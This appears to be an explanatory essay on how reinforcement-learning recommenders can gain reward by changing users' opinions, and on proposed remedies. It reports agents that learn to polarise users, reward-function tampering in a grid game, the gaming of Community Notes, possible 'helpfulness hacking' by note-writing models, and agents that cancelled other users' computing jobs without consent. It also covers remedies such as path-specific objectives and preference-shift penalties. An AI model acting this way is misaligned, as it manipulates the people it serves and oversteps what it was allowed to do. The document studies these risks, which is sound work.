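The numbers in this example are invented. A feed-ranking agent shows one user 30 political posts, one at a time, and gets a point for each click. The user clicks opposing posts with probability 0.1 and agreeable posts with an initial probability of 0.3. Each opposing post pushes the user further towards the user's own side, which multiplies the chance of a click on an agreeable post by 1.2, up to a cap of 0.75.

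If the agent shows only agreeable posts, it can expect 30 × 0.3 = 9 clicks. Suppose it opens with five opposing posts instead. Those bring only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 clicks, but by then the chance of a click on an agreeable post has risen to 0.3 × 1.2⁵, or about 0.75. The remaining 25 posts bring about 18.7 clicks, for a total of about 19.

| Opposing posts shown first | Later chance of a click on an agreeable post | Expected clicks over 30 posts |
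|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 19.2 |
| 6 | 0.75 (capped) | 18.6 |

An agent that values only the next click would never show an opposing post, because an agreeable post always has at least a 0.3 chance of a click, compared with 0.1 for an opposing post. The benefit of an opposing post comes entirely from later clicks. Even for an agent that counts those clicks, the five-post opening is behind on expected clicks until the eighth post.

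The agent doesn't have to look very far ahead, though. An agent's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward, and here each post is one step. With a horizon of four posts, the agent still does best by showing only agreeable ones. With a horizon of five, it does slightly better by opening with one opposing post (1.54 expected clicks against 1.5). Five is enough only because the invented user changes so quickly.

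### Causal influence diagrams

The example assumed that posts change the user and that the change brings clicks. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a way to look for such a connection before anyone has numbers. They use causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of a decision problem. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for its reward, and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the shape it comes from may affect the one it points to, while an arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows can't form a loop, so anything that changes over time, such as an opinion, needs a new circle for each moment.

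A simple diagram of a feed has a square for the choice of post, a diamond for clicks, and two circles for the user's opinion before and after reading the post. One arrow runs directly from the post to the clicks, because people click on posts they like. Another runs from the post to the later opinion, which has its own arrow to the clicks. The original opinion also has an arrow to the later one.

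An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can affect its reward by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when its arrows lead from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The user's later opinion lies on such a path, but the original opinion doesn't, because no arrow leads back to it from the post. The agent might benefit if the user had started with different opinions, but it can't change what they were.

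The formal definition uses a hypothetical. Let U be the total reward, X the variable and d a possible decision. U with the subscript X_d is the reward the agent would get if X turned out as it would have under d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and some d,

E[U_(X_d) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

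In the 30-post example, the best policy opens with five opposing posts. If the user saw the first of these but their opinion developed as if it had been an agreeable post, the chance of a click on an agreeable post would reach only 0.62, and the expected total would fall from about 19.2 clicks to about 16.1. The first post therefore adds about three expected clicks purely by changing the user's opinion.

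The path test can rule out an incentive but can't establish one. As Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an arrow means only that one thing can affect another, and the actual effect may be zero. The diagram also doesn't show how large an incentive is. It doesn't cover side effects either, and an agent may change people a great deal without gaining anything by it. The proof is for a single decision, but it extends to a series of posts if choosing a whole policy counts as the decision.

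### The path through hidden opinions

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies these diagrams to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. In the usual design, the state is a record of the user's recent behaviour, such as clicks in each category. The action is a recommendation, and the reward depends on clicks or likes. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A click n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as a click now, so with γ = 0 only the immediate click counts.

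This diagram omits the user's opinions and interests, which also affect what the user clicks on next. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a circle at each step for the user's hidden opinions and interests, with an arrow to the next recorded state. Another arrow runs from each recommendation to the opinions that follow it, because what people read can change what they think.

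The agent can now reach its reward by two routes. Its designers want it to use this one:

recommendation → click → reward

But the diagram also contains a longer one:

recommendation → changed opinions → click on a later recommendation → reward

The agent can learn to change people's opinions without any concept of an opinion. It only has to find in its records that some sequences of posts lead to more clicks than others.

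Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions of user tampering. Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at some step. The agent must be able to change the opinions, and the change must raise its expected reward, so a path in the diagram is not enough. In the 30-post example, tampering is learnable because the multiplier is 1.2. With a multiplier of 1, the diagram could be the same, but the agent would gain nothing from showing opposing posts.

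A recommender *exploits* tampering if its policy differs in at least one state from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Tampering can therefore be learnable without the recommender exploiting it.

The second definition resembles Kenton and colleagues' behavioural check for agency. Taken literally, it is too strict, because training involves chance and two runs in the same world can differ in some unimportant state. A fair test would compare many runs, and it would need a simulator because nobody can switch off the influence of posts on real people.

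### Changing the user and changing the reward function

User tampering is easy to confuse with an older worry, that an agent might alter its own reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the older worry with a grid game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. Visiting a user corrects these rewards, but the agent can also change them itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both rewards to +1, changing how the program scores the same outcome, and then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

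A recommender that polarises a user changes part of its environment, the user, but not the scoring. A click is still worth one point. In reinforcement learning, a transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, and the user's opinions are a hidden part of that function. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that user tampering is really a form of "transition tampering".

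Everitt and colleagues had drawn this boundary differently, writing that if social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, as some people suspect, then present-day systems already tamper with their reward process. Part of this disagreement is about labels, since Everitt and colleagues accept that a standard model doesn't specify which part of the world counts as the reward function. But the distinction matters in practice, because even if a company protected its reward code perfectly and kept accurate logs, user tampering would still increase the reward, since the extra clicks are real. Several remedies for reward-function tampering also fail here, because they assume that the hidden quantity doesn't affect what happens next, but people's opinions affect what they click.

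### What a simulated recommender learned

To see whether an agent would actually find this strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulator with three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. The agent made 30 recommendations to a user and got one point per click. The five types of user started with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
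| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposite side, the simulator multiplied their chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averaged more than 1, but no post polarised the centrist user. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the chance of clicking on one's own side's posts at 0.75 so that no user would click on everything.

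The agent saw only how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked, so it had to infer the user's type. It learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward to expect after each action in each state. With γ at 0.999, a click 29 steps away still counted for about 97% of an immediate one. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used plain Q-learning instead of the neural-network version that real recommenders tend to use. The plain version provably converges on the best policy, while a network might have settled on a harmless but suboptimal one. Their result is therefore better evidence about which policy earns the most reward than about which policy a typical commercial system would find.

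After training, they ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, the agent spent most of the first quarter of an episode showing centrist and left-wing posts, which let it identify them as left-wing. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

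The same agent, with the same reward, mostly showed centrists the centrist posts they already liked. It could not increase their clicks by changing them, and it did not try to change them. The three phases of profiling, polarising and satisfying also appeared with four types of user not included in its training, such as an extreme left-wing user who at first clicked on half of all left-wing posts.

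Kasirzadeh and Evans inferred exploitation from the pattern of recommendations. This seems reasonable, because if opposing posts had no effect on users, an agent that had already identified a left-wing user would gain nothing from showing them a long run of right-wing posts. Training the same agent with the polarisation switched off and comparing the policies would show exploitation directly.

A much simpler recommender earned a similar total reward. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever source had the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying because of this, since policies that didn't exploit tampering could do about as well, yet the agent learned the tampering policy every time they retrained it. The comparison suggests that a platform might lose little by giving up tampering.

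That second conclusion needs some care, because the simple recommender also polarises people. About three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side, which, with the multiplier from the 30-post example, raises the chance of a click from 0.3 to 0.52. By the formal definition it does not exploit tampering, because it would follow the same rule if posts had no effect on anyone. But some of its reward comes from users it has polarised by accident. So learned tampering earned little more than accidental polarisation did, and it remains unclear how much a feed would earn in this simulator if it left people's opinions alone.

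### How training can expose a short-sighted agent to the incentive

Building agents that optimise only for the next click solves the problem in the 30-post example, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this approach can fail when another part of the training process optimises over a longer period.

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users like, or by driving some users away so that those who remain are easier to predict. Such a shift isn't always bad. A car's collision warning is meant to prevent crashes, and preventing them changes the data it receives.

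Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Making an agent short-sighted is supposed to hide its incentive to change people. They tested this with a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should still defect every time, because it ignores the next round. Cooperating is like showing an opposing post, which also brings a loss now and a larger gain later.

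With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that happened to cooperate had better scores when the worst were replaced, so cooperation spread.

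One short-sighted agent failed even without this selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ = 0 five times, and in three of the runs the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated it had mostly cooperated the move before and scored 0, and when it defected it had mostly defected the move before and scored −0.5. It therefore credited its current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

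They also built a toy news recommender, in which seeing an article raised users' interest in its topic and users came back more if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. The simulator guaranteed that users would change to some extent, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be on a real site. But it shows that the way a company selects its models can strengthen the effect without any change to the reward.

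Instagram has a selection process that is at least comparable. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its main feed, which ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, much as X's does. Meta sets the weights by trying different values on live users and measuring the effect on a few company-wide goals. Even if each prediction concerns only the post being ranked, this tuning favours whatever weights serve those goals. Chen and colleagues also report that the paper's scoring method increased sessions and daily active users where Meta used it elsewhere in its apps.

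Meta's tuning is loosely comparable to population-based training, but it adjusts only the weights, while population-based training also copies everything a successful model has learned. Such tuning could reward changes in people only if the same people stayed under the same weights long enough to change. The same condition applies to an operator who runs several AI accounts and keeps the most popular ones.

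Short-sighted systems have no incentive to change people for the sake of later engagement, but they can still do so because people respond to what they see. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a group of users with varied tastes. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove their preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted one did this too, though less strongly, and scored better on the researchers' measure of unwanted change.

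### How easily real people change

Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into their simulator. They call their model greatly simplified and say they wanted only to test whether an agent would use such an effect if it existed. An earlier version of their paper inspired Sparr's 2022 thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, which traces the effect to a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues of people exposed to opposing views on social media. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that tampering is happening now, or even that current systems are capable of it.

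The simulator relies on two effects. Opposing posts must harden people's opinions, and people with harder opinions must click more on their own side's posts. Evidence of polarisation (whose strength in real feeds is a separate question) supports only the first effect, because someone could become more partisan but also get sick of political posts and might then click on fewer of them.

Whether the agent gains by changing people depends on the size of the effect. In the 30-post example, an opposing post loses the agent 0.2 expected clicks now. If that post multiplies the later chance of a click by m, the agent gains 0.3 × (m − 1) expected clicks on each agreeable post that follows. Over 30 posts, the gain exceeds the loss only if m is above about 1.023. If each opposing post raised the chance by a tenth of a percent (m = 1.001), the agent would need more than 660 further posts to make up the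 loss, even if the effect never faded.

Real users can also leave, while the simulated ones always stayed for all 30 recommendations. If each opposing post in the example had more than about a 14% chance of making the user quit for good, the five-post opening would earn less than showing agreeable posts throughout.

People may also adjust what they click when they notice what a feed is doing. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). If a user starts at x₀ and clicks on everything in a feed whose posts all express opinion u₀, they end up at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀, where η is the weight of their original opinion. If η is 0.8, a user who starts at −1 and sees only posts at 1 moves to −0.6. But a user who clicks less and less ends up back at −1, and one who adapts more flexibly can keep the change within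 a chosen limit. This result is theoretical and assumes that people know roughly how far they are willing to move, but most simulations of tampering leave out this kind of resistance.

However, the general argument doesn't depend on politics, because any lasting change in people that increases engagement would raise the agent's reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy because there is more content for them. An agent could therefore gain by encouraging an interest in a topic with a very large supply of videos, and people's tastes in videos may well be easier to change than their political opinions.

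*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment that gives some idea of how such changes can last. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from their new behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The campaign rather than the recommender started the change, and the researchers suggest that interventions like this can uncover tastes people already had. But the experiment shows that a recommender on a real platform can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the amount of undesirable influence recommenders have on preferences in practice had "yet to be measured".

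### How far ahead large platforms optimise

Many deployed recommenders still work mainly from immediate reactions. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a common industry practice of predicting whether a user will briefly engage with each item, then showing the item with the highest predicted chance. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that many industrial systems are still built around scoring each item separately. If such a system has no longer-term goal anywhere in its training or tuning, it has little incentive to give up a click now for more clicks later.

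Some large platforms have moved beyond this. Srinivas and colleagues added a reinforcement learning method to Meta's video feeds. It chooses a list of about ten videos together, considering how each affects the viewer's response to the next and whether the viewer will keep watching. Time spent rose by 1.14% on Instagram Reels and 0.72% on Facebook Video. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform. In it, an agent that planned over a whole session got 15.81% more watches of at least ten seconds than one that considered only the next step.

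For the invented user in the 30-post example, ten posts would be enough for tampering to increase clicks. Opening with five opposing posts would bring 4.2 expected clicks instead of 3. If someone's opinions take months to shift, neither a list nor a session is long enough for tampering to have this effect. An agent whose horizon is a single list or session is more likely to learn to hold people's attention for the evening than to change their politics.

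Planning over much longer periods is technically difficult. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) says that reinforcement learning in production often requires a lot of computation and is often unstable, and that systems which optimise one page at a time plan over relatively short periods. Even YouTube's 2019 recommender, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the cleanest public case of its kind, controlled only which videos entered the ranking process, not the final page. YouTube judged it by time spent watching.

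Companies therefore often predict a later outcome and use the prediction as the agent's reward. Pinterest has trained a ranking model on whether people return to pins they have saved, including over the following seven days. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test of this model with about 12 million users in each group. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports experiments lasting three to four weeks with a similar use of "downstream rewards" in Pinterest's home feed. The Chinese video company Kuaishou can't observe long-term retention in its offline search data, so *SaFRO* (2026) introduces a simulator that predicts whether a user will come back the next day.

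These methods can reward changes in people even though the agent doesn't plan. Suppose a certain kind of post makes people more habitual users, so they return more often. A model trained on past return visits will learn to score such posts highly, whether or not it represents why people come back, and a ranker that uses those scores will show more of them.

Kuaishou has also used reinforcement learning with a much longer horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system trained on the lasting relationship between a viewer and a creator. When Kuaishou gave it to 20% of the users of its short-video feed in late 2024, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The researchers consider even that retention gain highly significant for a company of Kuaishou's size. Retention would rise whether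 the system introduced viewers to creators they were always going to like or made them more attached to the app than they would otherwise have become.

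## Objectives that do not reward changing people

In the 30-post example, the agent polarised the user because a polarised user clicked more. Designers can try to remove this incentive by changing what the agent is rewarded for. Every proposal involves a trade-off, and most require a judgement about which changes in a person are legitimate.

### Shorter horizons

The simplest proposal is to reward an agent only for the next click or the next few. In the 30-post example, the agent had no incentive to polarise the user when its horizon was only four posts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, when one action can permanently change a person, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to make the change if the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could.

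A short horizon does not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon could learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A short horizon also rules out useful influence that takes time, such as teaching somebody a difficult subject. The horizon may not stay short in practice either, since Krueger and colleagues found that selecting the best of many short-sighted agents can bring back the long-term incentive.

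### Earlier preferences as a fixed standard

Another proposal keeps the long horizon but judges every post by what the user wanted at the start. A developer could fit a model of someone's preferences in January, freeze it, and use it to score the agent's choices until June. For the user in the 30-post example, the frozen model would score each agreeable post at 0.3 clicks and each opposing post at 0.1 throughout. Opening with five opposing posts would score 5 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.3 = 8, and showing only agreeable posts would score 9. The polarised user would still click more, but the agent would get no reward for the extra clicks.

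However, the agent also gets no reward for serving someone who has changed for good reasons. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what counts as a good response from Charlie, who currently endorses unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot keeps encouraging these patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Refitting the model every month may not help, because the chatbot will already have had a month to keep Charlie the same.

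Judging outcomes by a person's original preferences can even create a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man also named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

### Path-specific objectives

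*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving out only the reward that an agent gains by changing the user. Designers first mark some parts of the world, such as political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. The designers then choose a baseline for how the user's beliefs would develop by default. They score a post by estimating the reward that would follow if those beliefs kept to the baseline while everything else responded to the post.

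In symbols, an ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], where U is the total reward and Z_a is the course the user's beliefs take after that action. A path-specific agent maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is the course the beliefs would take under a default action ā. In a causal influence diagram, this amounts to deleting the arrows that carry the agent's influence to the user's beliefs, which removes the instrumental control incentive on them.

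The frozen model is the crudest version of this approach, with a baseline in which beliefs never change. Designers could instead set the baseline using a rule for how beliefs usually develop, or by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust.

A path-specific agent doesn't try to keep people as they are. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a game in which a person blocks the short path to an ice cream that the agent must reach before it melts. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and scores 10 points. The path-specific agent takes the long way round for 1 point, because its score assumes that the person stays on the path. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short path, which is now clear. This behaviour would be less appealing in a feed, where an agent that had polarised someone by accident would go on to serve them whatever they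 now clicked on.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender, treating users' interests as delicate. All three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in those interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. None stopped it, since even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift.

Removing the incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if its unintended influence is mostly harmless, a condition the paper calls stability. For some users, the posts they find most interesting given their current view of the world may also radicalise them. An agent with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show them those posts. The method also needs a causal model of how posts affect beliefs, and beyond a single step, experiments alone can't supply the numbers for it. Someone must also decide what counts as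 delicate. In the simulation, users' loyalty to the site did not, so the agent kept its incentive to make people come back more often. A designer worried about compulsive use would have counted loyalty as delicate.

### Penalising shifts in preferences

A penalty targets the change itself, whether or not the agent had an incentive to cause it. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues valued the posts a user picked in three ways and trained a recommender to maximise the weighted sum:

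reward = V(current) + ν₁ × V(initial) + ν₂ × V(natural)

V(current) is the value of those posts under the user's preferences at the time, which is ordinary engagement. V(initial) is their value under the preferences the user started with. V(natural) is their value under the preferences the user would have developed if a recommender had picked posts at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender. Posts that only the changed user would like score high on the first term and low on the other two. Up to rescaling, the objective equals engagement minus a penalty for the gap between the first term and each of the others.

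The researchers gave the three terms equal weight and measured the results on simulated users whose true preferences they knew:

| Recommender | V(current) | V(initial) | V(natural) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

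Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by showing people things they would originally have found worthless. The penalty fixed this but reduced the recommender's engagement by about 30%, which the paper calls slight. A company might disagree, especially since engagement fell below that of the plain short-horizon recommender. The rise in the total is also less impressive than it looks, because the training maximised that total.

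A real company would have to infer preferences from past choices, because it couldn't observe them directly, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues repeated the test with a neural network that had learned to do this. The penalised recommender still served the users' true preferences far better, with a total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network's estimates ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true total. An auditor who relied on such a network could pick the better of two systems and still badly underestimate the harm done by the worse one. The simulated users followed a theory from economics, and the researchers deliberately built a setting in which the recommender would gain by changing them, so the size of the penalty's benefit on a real platform is unknown.

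### Whose preferences should count

If someone discovers jazz through a feed, or learns from it that a favourite politician lied, their preferences move away from their initial ones and probably from their "natural" ones too, so the penalty counts both changes as faults. Using the natural baseline also leaves harmful changes unpenalised if they would have happened anyway, such as when someone's friends draw them into extremism.

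Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an agent whose user can change. All eight failed in at least some cases.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge the agent's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | Permits any influence the user ends up approving of |
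| Initial | The user's at the start | Lock-in, and cases like Derek's |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the agent | Cannot help the user improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, if the agent leaves their course unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Short-sighted | The user's now, for the next step only | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
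| Unambiguously desirable | Every set the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

An example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues shows the problem with always favouring a person's earlier preferences or always favouring their later ones. A user called Bob rates any conspiracy theory he sees at −100 points, but seeing one would turn him into a believer who rates each at 100. The earlier Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while the later Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. The ratings give no reason to prefer the earlier Bob, though most people will side with him. The same ratings could describe a teenager who hates piano lessons at first, comes to love them, and is later glad that somebody insisted. Always favouring the earlier self would end the lessons, while always favouring the later self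 would mean showing Bob the conspiracy theories.

The last objective in the table allows an agent to act only if every version of the person rates the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other passing policy beats for some versions without being worse for others. For Bob, only inaction passes. The mathematics is the same whether the agent would draw him towards conspiracy theories or piano lessons, but inaction seems right in the first case and wrong in the second.

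Designers must therefore either judge which influence is morally acceptable or build agents that do very little. Carroll, Foote and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people can help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

### Rewarding approval across groups

The objectives described so far concern one user at a time. In a community, a designer can also change how an agent's reward combines the reactions of different people. For example, bridging-based ranking rewards posts that win approval from groups that usually disagree.

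Suppose a community has two equal-sized groups. Post A gets approval from 60% of one group and 2% of the other, while post B gets approval from 25% of each. Ranking by average approval puts A first, with 31% to B's 25%. Ranking by the lower of the two groups' rates puts B first, with 25% to A's 2%. Under the second rule, an agent gains nothing by pleasing one group while alienating the other.

Under this rule, a post with 90% approval in one group and 20% in the other would also lose to B, although more than twice as many people approve of it. Bridging also leaves an incentive to change people, because an agent could still raise its reward by making the less approving group easier to please, either by reducing hostility or by getting people to care less about the subject.

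Community Notes is the best-known use of the idea. On X, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Nobody sorts the raters into groups. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain, the software infers viewpoints from past ratings, using this formula:

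predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous a rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note's own helpfulness is i_n, which stays low if all the note's support comes from one side, because the product accounts for most of that support. The product can't explain support from both sides, so i_n rises when both like the note. The core algorithm publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some other conditions.

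### What bridging has done for Community Notes

X used a form of majority rule until 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after X switched from that system. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps after the switch, and a score measuring this split fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But they disagreed more often, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32% to 39%.

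The same pattern appeared among contributors who were active in both periods, so new arrivals do not fully explain it. But other things on the platform were also changing, and Bertani and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the algorithm caused the difference. Independent evaluators scored notes from the later period higher on average, but with only 160 notes the difference was not statistically significant.

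The main complaint about Community Notes is that it publishes too few notes, too late. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites studies in which notes cut resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%, but also evidence that notes usually appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred. Of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or about 11%.

Part of the reason is that i_n depends on how many people have rated a note as well as on what they thought of it. If r is a note's average rating after the software has allowed for generosity and viewpoint, and k is the number of ratings, then

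i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

A note with an r of 0.6 scores only 0.32 after 10 ratings and needs 18 to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other condition of the core algorithm and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in simulations. The algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes when every rater rated every note, but more than 40% when ratings were realistically sparse, under all the conditions tested.

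The algorithm also places everyone on a single scale. In a community divided over several unrelated issues, agreement across the main divide may hide disagreement across the others. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* advises Meta to be careful about extending its own version abroad, particularly to repressive countries and places in crisis or conflict.

### Whether an agent could game a bridging score

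People can already game Community Notes. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on the system at X, showed that coordinated accounts can appear to hold opposing views and then fake agreement. Tests on historical data suggested that a minority of low-quality notes could cross the threshold for publication this way with only a few extra ratings. The tests covered only the core algorithm, without X's other protections, and X has since added defences. Suppressing helpful notes may be even easier. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the system stopped publishing them once about 12% of raters consistently marked them down.

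Publishing notes faster can make it harder for attackers to suppress them but easier for attackers to get them published. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence behind five notes that X has already published. Used alongside X's current system, this rule would cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it would raise the share that five accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%.

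An agent that writes notes doesn't need fake accounts, because it can learn what real raters approve of. X has allowed AI systems to write notes since July 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a report by Indicator that eight AI bots write half of X's notes. Human raters still decide which notes appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a language model to maximise a predicted i_n. A second model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond to a draft, and the software would calculate i_n from those predictions.

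Li and colleagues acknowledge two risks. A model could learn "helpfulness hacking", writing polished, neutral-sounding notes that persuade both sides without being accurate, or it could settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest rewarding novelty as well as a high score, and giving raters AI tools that argue for and against a note. They do not measure either risk, but both are plausible because the score measures whether opposed groups approve of a note, not whether it is true. An agent that chose its own subjects might also stick to scams and fake photographs, where the two sides already agree, much as the reply-seeking agent on Instagram stuck to the colour of shirts.

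### One agent for everyone or one each

Community Notes produces one result that everyone sees. If each member has a personal agent instead, there may be no agent responsible for how the group fares. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everybody with personal agents that could message each other. It used 77 scenarios in which people's requests competed for something shared. Depending on the environment, this was a computing budget for researchers, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code, or an order or booking for a group of friends or travellers.

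Separate agents did worse overall than a single agent in all four environments. Within the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. When handling shared orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Selfishness explains only part of this, because many agents in larger teams never acted. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents sharing the computing budget, the proportion that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the shared bookings, users' requests were nearly always sent to the agent that finalised the order, but they often arrived after that agent had committed.

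These failures could often be fixed without merging the agents. Claude teams of four or eight divided the computing budget better than the single agent when they had a leader instructed to put the most valuable work first. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

In these tests, some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, and the runs in which this happened usually scored higher. An agent trained only to raise the group's total could therefore learn to override individual members. The agents tested weren't learning from engagement, so the results provide little evidence about manipulation.

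## Language models trained on the approval of an audience

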